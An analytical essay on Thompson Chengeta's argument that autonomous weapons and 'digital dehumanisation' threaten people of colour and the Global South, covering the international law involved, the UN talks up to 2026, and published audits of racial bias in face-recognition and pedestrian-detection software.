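# Thompson Chengeta's racial justice critique of autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation

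## Chengeta, autonomous weapons and the idea of digital dehumanisation

Thompson Chengeta is a Zimbabwean lawyer and a professor of international law and AI technologies at Liverpool John Moores University. He studies autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Chengeta argues that these weapons are not a neutral technology, and that they can be racially biased, will mainly harm people of colour and the Global South, and will continue colonial patterns of violence. He uses "Global South" to mean poorer and formerly colonised countries, as well as subjugated peoples inside rich ones.

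He has made this case as a scholar and as a campaigner with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition also argues against what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which people are reduced to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. The two arguments overlap but object to slightly different things.

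### Chengeta's work

Chengeta took his first law degree at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, and he holds master's degrees from Pretoria and Harvard and a doctorate from Pretoria. *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a profile from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists the subjects of his theses as targeted killing by drone, human control of military AI, and the international law of autonomous weapons. He was one of the experts who researched and drafted the report that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented to the Human Rights Council in 2013. States took up autonomous weapons at the UN largely in response to that report.

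Chengeta's early case against autonomous weapons rested on dignity. In *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016), he drew on ubuntu, a Nguni word for humanity and for the idea that people become persons through other people. He traced ubuntu as a political philosophy to Zimbabwe's independence struggle. He wrote that in the 1970s the word could mean a humanity that black people had and white people lacked, but that by 1980 it had come to include everyone. From this he concluded that even an enemy is not vermin to be killed with "some kind of mechanised pesticide", and that ubuntu rules out leaving life-and-death decisions to robots.

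Chengeta conceded that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers dangerous work and might save civilians, because robots do not act out of malice. His objection therefore did not depend on the weapons working badly. He also complained that few African states took part in the UN meetings, although the weapons and the rules on them affect African countries. He pressed for African leadership in a 2018 newspaper piece, *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots*.

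Chengeta's current posts are not entirely clear, because his profiles conflict and most are undated. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists him, as of June, as a Liverpool professor and a member of the board, which advises the UN Secretary-General. António Guterres invited him to join from January 2024, according to Pindula News' *Zimbabwean Lawyer Thompson Chengeta Appointed To UN Disarmament Advisory Board* (2023). The evidence for his campaign post is less recent. The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, calls him lead campaigner for Africa in a profile from 2024 or later, and HCSS calls him Africa region lead and spokesperson. Pretoria lists his post on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons as current, while HCSS lists it as past.

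The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, resolved in February 2021 to study AI and robotics, and released a draft in spring 2025. Both profiles name Chengeta as the study's principal investigator, but Dersso (2025), the commissioner in charge, thanks him in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* as the consultant providing technical assistance.

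### The weapons and the law

In Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), the campaign's researcher Catherine Connolly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, for a period after activation, can use force without further human approval, with sensor processing determining the target, place and time. One system that concerns her is the Kargu-2, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives on its target) with automatic target recognition.

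An AI targeting system differs from an autonomous weapon in that it proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) cites reports that Israel used such software in Gaza to suggest people to strike, and that officers quickly approved vast numbers of its suggestions. The campaign argues that such nominal approval is not far from no approval, and that an army could make the software part of an autonomous weapon by connecting it to a strike platform. Both points are fair, but a record of what targeting software did in one war is evidence about that software and the people who approved its output, and does not show how weapons that attack on their own behave.

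Three bodies of law are relevant to autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law governs how parties fight a war, protecting people who take no part in the fighting and restricting the weapons that fighters may use. The law on the resort to force determines when one state may use force against another. The UN Charter generally forbids such force except in cases such as self-defence. Human rights law protects individuals in peace and war, and includes the rights to life, dignity and freedom from discrimination.

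States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that covers only armed conflict. Chengeta disputes that choice of forum. The talks have not yet produced binding rules. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies wrote in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that Guterres was still urging delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating such rules at the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

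### How digital dehumanisation works

Stop Killer Robots describes an autonomous weapon as working in four steps. A camera, heat sensor or pressure sensor detects a person. Software turns the reading into data, such as a weight, a heat signature or a pattern of movement. It then compares the data with a target profile, a general description, built beforehand by people, of what to attack. If the data match, the weapon uses force. Whoever launched it may not know whom it will strike, where or when.

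Most of the moral questions concern the profile. Somebody chose the characteristics in it and the older data behind it, and Connolly doubts that users can understand everything that falls within it. A profile can describe a vehicle or a person, and the campaign's policy distinguishes between the two. In *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), Stop Killer Robots seeks bans on systems that use sensors to target people directly and on systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control, which means enough human judgement over a use of force for a person to understand it, direct it and answer for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar call in August 2026 for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target human beings, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

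Weapons are the most extreme case of digital dehumanisation. Connolly's examples start with algorithms that grade students, refuse loans and wrongly flag benefit claimants for fraud. She grants that digitising information about people is not always a problem, so the definition requires both a reduction to data and a decision that harms. It is still very broad, covering both a refused loan and a death, which on her scale differ only in severity.

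The term "digital dehumanisation" is older than Connolly's paper, and race was one of several concerns it covered from the start. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, had outlined it in a blog post before Stop Killer Robots held a panel on it on 10 June 2021 at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. The campaign's *RightsCon* records the early wording, in which reliance on software makes a person "something to be acted upon", an object without rights or agency. Mutale Nkonde, who directs AI for the People, named racial discrimination as one aspect of this. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that teaching software to tell civilians from combatants is nothing like teaching it to tell dogs from cats, and that the result is crude stereotyping which its makers present as precision. Sarah Shoker raised sex and age, pointing out that assumptions about "military-aged males" often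 mean boys as young as 15 are counted as combatants.

Early in 2023, 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica with digital dehumanisation as a central theme, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. Costa Rica's government then held a regional conference on 23 and 24 February, and more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments endorsed its Belén Communiqué. The governments wrote of preventing "further dehumanization of warfare", which is close to the campaign's phrase but omits "digital".

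By 2025 the term was an established part of how the campaign described its purpose. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 17 October that it supports norms to "counter digital dehumanisation", and in its submission on military AI that year it also applied the idea to AI targeting systems. The mission statement on Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page uses the same wording.

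### Which people?

The Stop Killer Robots campaign discusses race at more length on a separate, undated page, arguing that racism operates at every stage of a technology, from design to regulation. Datasets for training facial recognition measurably favour light-skinned, masculine faces. Predictive policing directs officers to poor and Black neighbourhoods and feeds databases based more on profiling than on what individuals did.

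The campaign also writes that former colonial powers in North America and Western Europe have been the largest producers of weapons, and have tested and deployed them widely in colonised countries and small island states. It expects autonomous weapons to entrench this pattern, but lists no specific tests as support. This historical argument needs different evidence from the argument about biased software, because such software would endanger people of colour even in a country that was never colonised, while a weapon with no measurable bias could still be sent first to places whose people have the least power to object. Hassen's comparison in allAfrica with cluster munitions, which foreign manufacturers made and which have done lasting harm to African civilians, is relevant to the historical argument.

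Chengeta approaches the same history through law. In *Examining the jus ad bellum – jus in bello-human rights law dichotomy*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) start from what they call African freedom ethics, meaning freedom from violence, from the domination of one people by another, and from discrimination. The article appeared in May 2026, but Chengeta and Manyatera consulted their internet sources in November 2021 and still describe autonomous weapons as not yet publicly deployed. Stop Killer Robots was already referring to reported use of these weapons by May 2025, in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

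Chengeta and Manyatera come closest to the campaign in a passage on data, which draws on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose 2019 book *The Costs of Connection* argues that data colonialism appropriates social life through the continuous extraction of personal data, much as colonial powers appropriated land, bodies and natural resources. Chengeta and Manyatera argue further that with autonomous weapons, the data taken from people are used for violence against those same people, and that the "digital native" dies just as colonised people died so that others could enjoy their resources. They cite the 2021 RightsCon panel among their references on data exploitation in weapons development.

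That reference does not fully support the passage. The panel's speakers were mainly concerned with how software classifies people, and the campaign's definition depends on what others do with the data, regardless of who collected it. Chengeta and Manyatera also point to reports of Western and Chinese companies seeking African faces to train facial recognition, on which they think autonomous weapons rely heavily. However, Connolly's heat and pressure sensors don't need faces, and the passage names no weapon trained on African data. If facial recognition is flawed because its datasets contain too few dark-skinned faces, collecting more is part of the remedy, but Chengeta and Manyatera call that collection appropriation. Extraction is easier to demonstrate with minerals. Dersso notes that military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which Africa has in abundance and whose mining fuels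 conflict there.

The larger difference is that the campaign's definition covers anyone whom a machine reduces to data, whereas Chengeta's argument about race concerns which people the weapons will be used against. If one rich country's army used an unbiased autonomous weapon against another's, that would still be digital dehumanisation under the campaign's definition. Chengeta's argument from ubuntu would also be an objection to that weapon, but his argument about race would hardly apply.

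### Is it new?

Many older weapons are also used without regard to the individual. Gunners shell a map square without knowing who is in it. A landmine is even closer to the campaign's four steps, since it detects pressure and explodes when the pressure is high enough. If that is dehumanising, the wrong predates digital weapons and the word "digital" adds little. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) consider a version of this objection to their own argument, that an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone with the same payload leave the same burnt and torn bodies.

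Renic and Schwarz reply that the wrong lies in the process of targeting. Image-recognition software treats a picture as an array of numbers, compares it with labelled examples and returns a category with a confidence percentage. It can classify a person as an "enemy" because of a statistical resemblance, whatever that person has done or intends. Renic and Schwarz admit that soldiers often judge badly too, but argue that soldiers can at least weigh whether someone is liable to be attacked, which the software cannot do.

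Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons in a history of what they call systematic killing, in which an organisation kills people because of the category it has put them in and divides responsibility along a chain of people. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives that resembled a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag". American forces in Vietnam measured success by body count, and a conical hat or loose black clothing could make a villager a potential enemy. In the American drone programme, according to an intelligence source, a target was called a "selector" instead of by his name. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to worsen the harm that such killing does to the people targeted and to the moral agency of those who kill. They expressly do not equate the weapons with genocide.

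This is a good answer to the drone comparison. It also answers the artillery comparison if a commander can hold fire on learning that families have moved into the map square. It does not answer the comparison with mines, which have no more capacity for judgement than the software, but campaigners can accept that because the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty already prohibits anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. A harder problem for Renic and Schwarz is that people did the sorting and the killing in every one of their historical cases. Armies can evidently reduce human beings to categories without autonomous weapons, and the same worry extends to AI targeting systems with an officer nominally in charge. The claim that autonomy would make matters worse is a forecast by analogy.

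Defenders of the weapons expect the opposite. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects machines without anger or frustration to behave better than soldiers, and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that such weapons make no decisions and only execute rules that people wrote. Renic and Schwarz answer Heller by quoting Chengeta, who wrote in 2020 that designers who leave every critical decision to a machine have in fact delegated legal and ethical judgement to it. Their one detailed colonial case, Kitchener's campaign against the Boers, fits Chengeta's argument about race less well. Kitchener's army targeted a whole population, as Chengeta would expect of a colonial power, but the Boers were themselves settlers of European descent. Thabo Mbeki, in the speech that Chengeta and Manyatera reproduce at length as a statement of African freedom ethics, calls himself a grandchild who lays fresh flowers on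 Boer graves.

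## The argument from law and history

Chengeta made his case about race most fully in *Autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of Chatham House's *Reclaiming human rights in a changing world order* (2022). The chapter addresses the accountability gap, in which a weapon does unlawful harm and the law cannot hold any person responsible. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not foresee what it will do, in which case a prosecutor cannot prove the guilty intention that serious crimes usually require. An armed force might also use such a weapon in a way that nobody can trace to that force. Either way, the victims may get no remedy, although the UN's convention against racial discrimination entitles victims of racist violence to one.

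Other critics had already described this gap, but Chengeta objects that they rarely specified who the victims would be. He found that none of the six reports from the UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019 mentioned racism, racial bias or racial discrimination. He doesn't think the omission was accidental. Following the philosopher Charles Mills, he regards white supremacy as a political system that people seldom name. He urges diplomats to name the victims, as protesters against police killings do.

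### From police violence to a machine

Chengeta begins with human conduct because the bias he fears predates autonomous weapons. He cites the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which criticised American police for racial profiling and excessive force against minorities and treated the problem as structural. He then argues that those responsible often go unpunished.

Chengeta's evidence of impunity is weaker than his evidence of bias. It includes Black Lives Matter protesters' complaints, the failure to prosecute anyone for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and some Western governments' refusal to pay compensation for slavery. Only the protesters' complaints are about police killings, and he gives no figures for how often officers or soldiers escape prosecution.

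Chengeta's last step concerns machines, and he uses the killing of George Floyd as his example. In May 2020 Derek Chauvin, a white police officer in Minneapolis, killed Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck while a bystander filmed. Chengeta attributes the protests that followed partly to the public being able to see Chauvin do it. He asks what would have happened if an autonomous weapon had killed Floyd. Because a machine has "no soul to damn" and "no body to kick", he argues, people would find it easier to call the killing a machine error than to call it racist.

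Chengeta had written a more detailed hypothetical case for a UN workshop. In it, the police of an imaginary city called Zura send autonomous weapons only into Doomlee, a poor district where most residents are people of colour, although scientists have warned that the machines are bad at identifying dark-skinned people. Crime falls, no officer dies there, and a shopkeeper is pleased. A teenager whose friend was shot by one of the machines says the killing was racist, and people tell him that machines don't see colour. A woman who called the police about domestic violence feels less human because they sent a machine.

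The police of Zura would be more exposed than Chengeta suggests. They chose one district and ignored a warning, and both decisions would leave records. A prosecutor might treat the ignored warning as recklessness. The state would also be responsible for its police force under international law. The convention against racial discrimination covers measures with a discriminatory "purpose or effect", so the teenager would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. His claim would be weaker under the American constitution, because the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976. A police force that said it was only fighting crime could well defeat it.

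Floyd's case is also unusual because a jury convicted Chauvin of murder in 2021, which Chengeta does not discuss. If officers usually go unpunished, as he argues, then most victims already lack the accountability that replacing officers with machines would remove. They would still lose the chance of a case like Floyd's, in which the public sees one person do the killing and a court convicts that person.

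### Does the argument need "white fragility"?

Chengeta uses the sociologist Robin DiAngelo's concept of "white fragility" to explain why the public would accept claims of machine error. The term refers to white people's defensiveness when someone suggests that they take part in racism. Chengeta argues that this defensiveness already leads many white people to explain away police killings, and that machines would give racism "a thicker cloak of invisibility".

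The linguist John McWhorter, in *The Dehumanizing Condescension of White Fragility* (2020), objected that DiAngelo treats a white person's disagreement as further evidence of fragility, which leaves no acceptable way to disagree. He also thought her book talked down to Black people by treating them as too easily hurt. The first objection is serious for Chengeta's use of DiAngelo's theory. If a police force blamed a faulty sensor, this would count as fragility under the theory whether or not the sensor was faulty, so the theory could not help an investigator tell a malfunction from an excuse.

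The case for an accountability gap does not depend on DiAngelo's theory of white psychology. Human Rights Watch derives the gap from the weapons themselves, because it is hard to hold operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and the law makes it difficult to sue the programmers. Any government, whatever the race of its leaders, has an interest in blaming the machine. Chengeta also offers a simpler explanation, that people take accidents lightly when they happen to others. His distinctive claim is that people of colour would suffer most of the gap's effects. That depends on where and against whom states use the weapons, and DiAngelo's theory provides no evidence about either.

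### "Unintended engagements"

Chengeta finds that American policy already uses the language of machine error. In the UN talks, the United States promised "practical steps to reduce the risk of unintended engagements". The Pentagon defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects its operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. The possible causes of weapon failure it lists include coding errors, jamming and enemy decoys.

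Chatham House printed two objections from Chengeta to this phrase. One is that humanitarian law requires armies to refrain from indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, not merely to reduce them, so "minimizing" has no place in it. This is partly mistaken. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on civilians outright. But it also requires armies to take feasible precautions with a view to avoiding, "and in any event to minimizing", incidental harm to civilians, and the American phrase is compatible with that duty.

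He also asks who would be the target of these unintended engagements, and this objection is harder to answer. If the developer knows how often a weapon makes mistakes and the commander knows where it will operate, they can foresee who is likely to die from its mistakes. Calling those deaths unintended is accurate, since the commander did not want them, but it omits that the commander could have expected them.

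### New grounds for banning a weapon

A weapon is illegal per se if the law bans it for what it is rather than for how it is used in a given case. Chengeta proposed in the 2022 chapter that states should be able to ban a weapon per se when it is inconsistent with the right not to suffer discrimination. Chengeta and Manyatera develop the proposal in their 2026 article. They write that humanitarian law has three grounds for such a ban: the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, it causes superfluous injury, or it severely damages the environment. They would add racial discrimination and a weapon's tendency to make it easier for one state to attack another or for one people to dominate another.

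As worded, these additions would condemn many ordinary weapons. The American officers whom the UN committee criticised carried pistols and batons. If disproportionate use against one race made a weapon illegal per se, police pistols would be illegal in the United States. Cruise missiles, aircraft carriers and armed drones all make it easier to attack a distant country. But cheap drones can also help a weak state resist a strong one, so it is hard to say which weapons favour aggression on balance.

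A narrower rule on discrimination could avoid the problem, though it would ban much less than Chengeta and Manyatera want. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature when even a careful user cannot direct it at a military target. Firing an accurate rifle into a crowd is a crime, but it doesn't make the rifle an illegal weapon. Similarly, a weapon could count as discriminatory by nature if its method of selecting people failed more often for one race, whoever used it. Pistols would pass this test, as would an autonomous weapon that attacks only radar stations. An autonomous weapon that recognises faces might fail, but the manufacturer could make it lawful by improving the software.

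The ground about aggression cannot be repaired in a similar way, because whether an attack is aggression depends on the attacking state's reasons and not on its weapon. This is one reason lawyers keep humanitarian law apart from the law on the resort to force. Chengeta and Manyatera point out that the separation is fairly recent and took shape while European states were building empires. But they also describe the doctrine of just war that preceded it, under which people who fought without a just cause were criminals with no rights. A colonial government could have used that doctrine against a rebellion. They do not want to bring it back, only to have states give the separate bodies of law equal weight when judging a new weapon.

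Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a government to check whether the protocol or "any other rule of international law" that applies to it would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could count the ban on racial discrimination among those rules. But the review might lead to limits on how police or soldiers use the weapon rather than a ban on it.

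The article's proposed Principle Against Discrimination and Oppression is vaguer. It would apply to AI development, use and policymaking, but Chengeta and Manyatera do not define a breach or name a body to judge one. Their more practical recommendation is a treaty against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. If a person has to understand and direct each attack, somebody can be held responsible without a court first having to decide whether the weapon is racist.

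### What humanitarian law says about race

Chengeta and Manyatera justify the new ground partly by saying that humanitarian law has no "elaborate rules" on discrimination. That is fair, but they leave out the rules it does have. Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires humane treatment for people who take no active part in the fighting, "without any adverse distinction" founded on race, colour, religion or similar criteria. Additional Protocol I repeats the rule and lists apartheid among its grave breaches. In the Red Cross's study of customary law, the rule is broader and bans adverse distinction in any application of humanitarian law.

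An army that took fewer precautions for civilians of one race would break the broader version of the rule. It is less clear how the rule applies if a weapon mistakes dark-skinned civilians for fighters more often than other civilians, but the army uses the same settings everywhere and singles nobody out. Article 3 mainly protects people already in an enemy's hands, such as prisoners and the wounded, and none of these texts mentions unequal error rates. Chengeta and Manyatera could have argued for extending the existing rule to cover such error rates, which would require less of states than a new ground for banning weapons.

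### The history behind the article

Chengeta and Manyatera also distrust humanitarian law because of who wrote it. They trace the law to the first Geneva Convention, which twelve European states negotiated in 1864, and write that the same imperial powers met in Berlin twenty years later to partition Africa. The two groups only partly overlapped. The twelve included Switzerland and three of the smaller German states, which had no colonies, and Britain didn't join the convention until 1865.

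Two other statements are wrong. According to the article, most of these powers "did not abolish slavery until as late as 1948", the year of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. France and Denmark abolished slavery in their colonies in 1848, the Netherlands in 1863, and Portugal and Spain had followed by 1886. Forced labour in African colonies did last well into the twentieth century and would have supported a similar point. The article also describes all African countries as being under colonial rule in 1949, when states negotiated the present Geneva Conventions. Ethiopia, Liberia and Egypt were independent by then, and South Africa governed itself under a white minority. Egypt and Ethiopia sent delegations to Geneva, and one of the article's own footnotes mentions "limited" African participation.

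These errors don't change the fact that most Africans had no say in the 1949 conventions. But newly independent states helped write Additional Protocol I between 1974 and 1977, and the ground about environmental damage comes from that protocol. They also secured a paragraph that extends the law of international wars to peoples fighting colonial domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes. Chengeta and Manyatera cite this paragraph, but only when they discuss the scope of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The paragraph counts against their conclusion that African freedom ethics are absent from humanitarian law.

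Chengeta and Manyatera write that, according to UN reports, civilians in Muslim communities suffer disproportionately when states use force across borders against terrorism. They cite paragraph 22 of A/75/18, a report of the UN racial discrimination committee. Later in the article they cite the same paragraph on racial profiling and police brutality in the United States, and everything they quote from it concerns policing. Evidence about American police cannot establish the claim about Muslim civilians, though that claim may well be right, given where the United States has carried out drone strikes.

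### The dispute over forum

In *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework ...* (2022), an essay in a volume in Heyns's memory, Chengeta argues that states narrowed the discussion of autonomous weapons when they moved it from the Human Rights Council to the CCW. He expects states to use the weapons in war, in strikes on suspected terrorists outside any war, and in policing. The CCW covers only war, and its protocol on mines expressly excludes riots.

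Governments can ban a weapon in war and still let their police use it. Chengeta's example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use them. A CCW ban could therefore leave the police of a city like Zura free to keep using autonomous weapons. This argument is stronger than the ones from slavery and empire because it depends only on what the treaties cover.

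Chengeta also objects that the CCW works by consensus. In an earlier chapter, *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* (2021), he argued that states were unlikely to reach consensus on rules based on values such as dignity, which they understand differently.

Several governments preferred the CCW. Canada pointed out in 2021 that the treaty's members include the major military powers, and France and Germany valued it for being multilateral. Russia wanted the discussion kept strictly within the treaty's scope.

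States openly disputed the place of human rights law at the expert group's meeting of 2–8 December 2021. Israel wanted to delete the words "international human rights law" from the draft report, arguing that the CCW is about humanitarian law. India said it could not accept the words there or anywhere else in the report. Australia said that humanitarian law is the more specific law in armed conflict, but that human rights law applies in some circumstances. India's position does not fit neatly with Chengeta and Manyatera's account of powerful states shutting out the values of the Global South, because India is a former colony.

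Israel and India wanted human rights law kept out of the report, but the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had taken nearly the opposite position earlier that year. Its Resolution 473, which ordered the study that Chengeta later worked on, calls for global rules on AI to take account of ubuntu and of freedom from racial discrimination and from the domination of one people by another. It also asks states to make the main rule, meaningful human control, a principle of human rights law. The commission's resolutions do not bind states, and this one shares so much of Chengeta's vocabulary that it is better treated as evidence of the commission's position than as independent support for his argument.

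### The talks since 2021

Chengeta and Manyatera's account of the UN talks stops in December 2021, but race came up after that. In May 2023 the expert group's draft report referred to bias in passing, and the Philippine delegate asked for a clearer reference to the risks of racial and gender bias. Canada also commented on the wording.

By October 2026 most governments wanted to negotiate additional rules on autonomous weapons. A UN General Assembly draft resolution calling on CCW members to agree such rules passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to Hassen's analysis in allAfrica. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone were among the sponsors, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. The resolution concerns the use of autonomous weapons in conflict, so it would not have met Chengeta's objection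 about policing.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the next month. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the CCW's 128 members nevertheless failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia first blocked the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia,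 and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

States have not agreed on a treaty text or on a clause about discrimination or human rights. Chengeta was right to doubt that the CCW could reach consensus. He and Manyatera want states to negotiate through the General Assembly instead, where a single government cannot block a text and where rules could cover policing as well as war. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Chengeta and Manyatera name five countries as developers of autonomous weapons, and three of them, the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against even the October resolution.

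## Tests of racial bias in AI systems

In Chengeta's imaginary Zura, the police ignored a warning that their machines were bad at identifying dark-skinned people. Researchers have measured this weakness in real software. However, they tested civilian products, mostly ones that analyse faces, and many weapons do not analyse faces.

### How bias gets into a targeting system

The word "bias" can be neutral. A weapon that attacks one type of enemy tank has a bias towards that tank, which its users want. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes the bias that worries diplomats as skewed performance that treats people unjustifiably differently because of traits such as race, gender or class.

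Such bias often starts with the training data. Software that learns from examples usually performs worst on people who rarely appear in them, but people who appear often can also be at risk. News media publish more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, according to *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published in August 2025. Software trained on those pictures may be more likely to classify Black people as threats.

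People also label the examples, and may label them wrongly. If analysts in an earlier war recorded every young man near a firefight as a combatant, the software will learn to do the same. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also warns that military records, in which most fighters are men, could lead a weapon to mistake male civilians for targets.

Sensors cannot detect hostile intent, so developers choose a measurable proxy for it. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example that an army might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Proxies for harmlessness can also fail. Experts at a SIPRI workshop discussed a weapon that spares anyone who raises both arms, and pointed out that people in some cultures surrender differently.

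A system can also become less accurate when an army moves it to a new place, or when conditions in the same place change. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during a conflict. Software that estimates civilian presence from pre-war data could miss many disabled people.

Finally, operators may trust the output too much, which researchers call automation bias. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". An officer who read Arabic could have corrected the mistake in seconds, but an autonomous weapon would not allow such a check.

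### What the face-recognition audits measured

The best-known early audit is *Gender Shades*, which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested gender classification products from Microsoft, the Chinese company Megvii and IBM on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent.

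Human Rights Watch cites these results, among others, and concludes that an AI-equipped weapon would misidentify people of colour more often. But the three products classified people by gender and did not identify individuals, so their errors were different from mistaking someone for a wanted person.

In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested software that identifies people by their faces. It ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people and counted false matches, in which software mistakes two people for the same person. Many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. When algorithms compared one photograph with another, false matches were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian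 faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the gap. Among algorithms that search a whole database for a face, the fairest were also among the most accurate.

More recent tests still find large racial gaps in the accuracy of some products. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software police use to search their national database of faces. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent.

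Those figures depend on how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. According to the Guardian, police chiefs had ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The government said it had bought replacement software that showed no significant bias in testing. The episode supports Chengeta's suspicion of the institutions that use such software, since police went back to the earlier setting knowing it was more biased.

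### From faces to weapons

Pedestrian detection for self-driving cars is closer than facial recognition to what a weapon might do, because the software looks for a body rather than a particular face. In 2023 the computer scientist Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors were about 7.5 percentage points less accurate for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people, and nearly 20 points less accurate for children than for adults. A later version of the study emphasised the gap for children rather than the gap for skin tone. The results may not apply to drones, because their cameras look down from much further away, where a person may be a few pixels tall and skin colour barely visible.

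The comparison is even weaker for other sensors. Skin of every colour gives off heat almost equally well, so a thermal camera has no direct equivalent of the failures in *Gender Shades*. A weapon that homes in on radar signals does not detect people.

Such weapons can still be biased through the proxies they use to identify targets. The SIPRI workshop considered loitering munitions that recognise arms depots and command posts by their shape, layout and building materials. If the developers did not know how people build and worship in a region, the weapon might misclassify a religious gathering as enemy activity. Its errors would then affect people of a particular place or religion, and could mainly affect people of colour even if the weapon did not detect skin colour.

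The effect of a detection failure also depends on what the software is used for. If a weapon that hunts people fails to detect those with dark skin, the failure protects them. If an army uses the same software to count civilians near a target, the failure puts them in greater danger, because the commander will underestimate how many people the attack might kill. A finding that software recognises Black people less well therefore doesn't settle whether its use would kill more of them.

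Direct evidence about racial bias in weapons is scarce. SIPRI's researchers relied on published work, five interviews and the workshop, where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. They took no measurements of their own, and neither they nor Human Rights Watch give an error rate by race for any weapon. The civilian audits show that developers can build and sell software that fails one race far more often than another, but they cannot provide error rates for weapons.

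### Could machines be fairer than soldiers?

Human soldiers are biased too, and Arkin, the roboticist who expects machines to behave better than they do, based his case partly on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Arkin argued that a robot can wait to fire until its target is more certain, because it has no fear for its life. He supported a moratorium until the weapons were good enough, and did not claim that existing ones were.

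Bias may also be easier to find and correct in software than in soldiers, because an auditor can show a program the same million images twice and change only the faces. After *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the products again and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, but only to 17 per cent for IBM. An Amazon product that the first audit had not covered misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM improved their products after researchers published the failures, but armies and their suppliers seldom allow outsiders to run such tests.

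SIPRI describes further obstacles. Contractors may keep their training data secret, and the developers of a general-purpose model may not know where an army will use it. Better data about a population usually requires more surveillance of it. Some data, such as footage of soldiers surrendering, are scarce. More data may not help. Human Rights Watch describes a researcher's test of a model that would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. With more data, the model made the same mistake with higher confidence.

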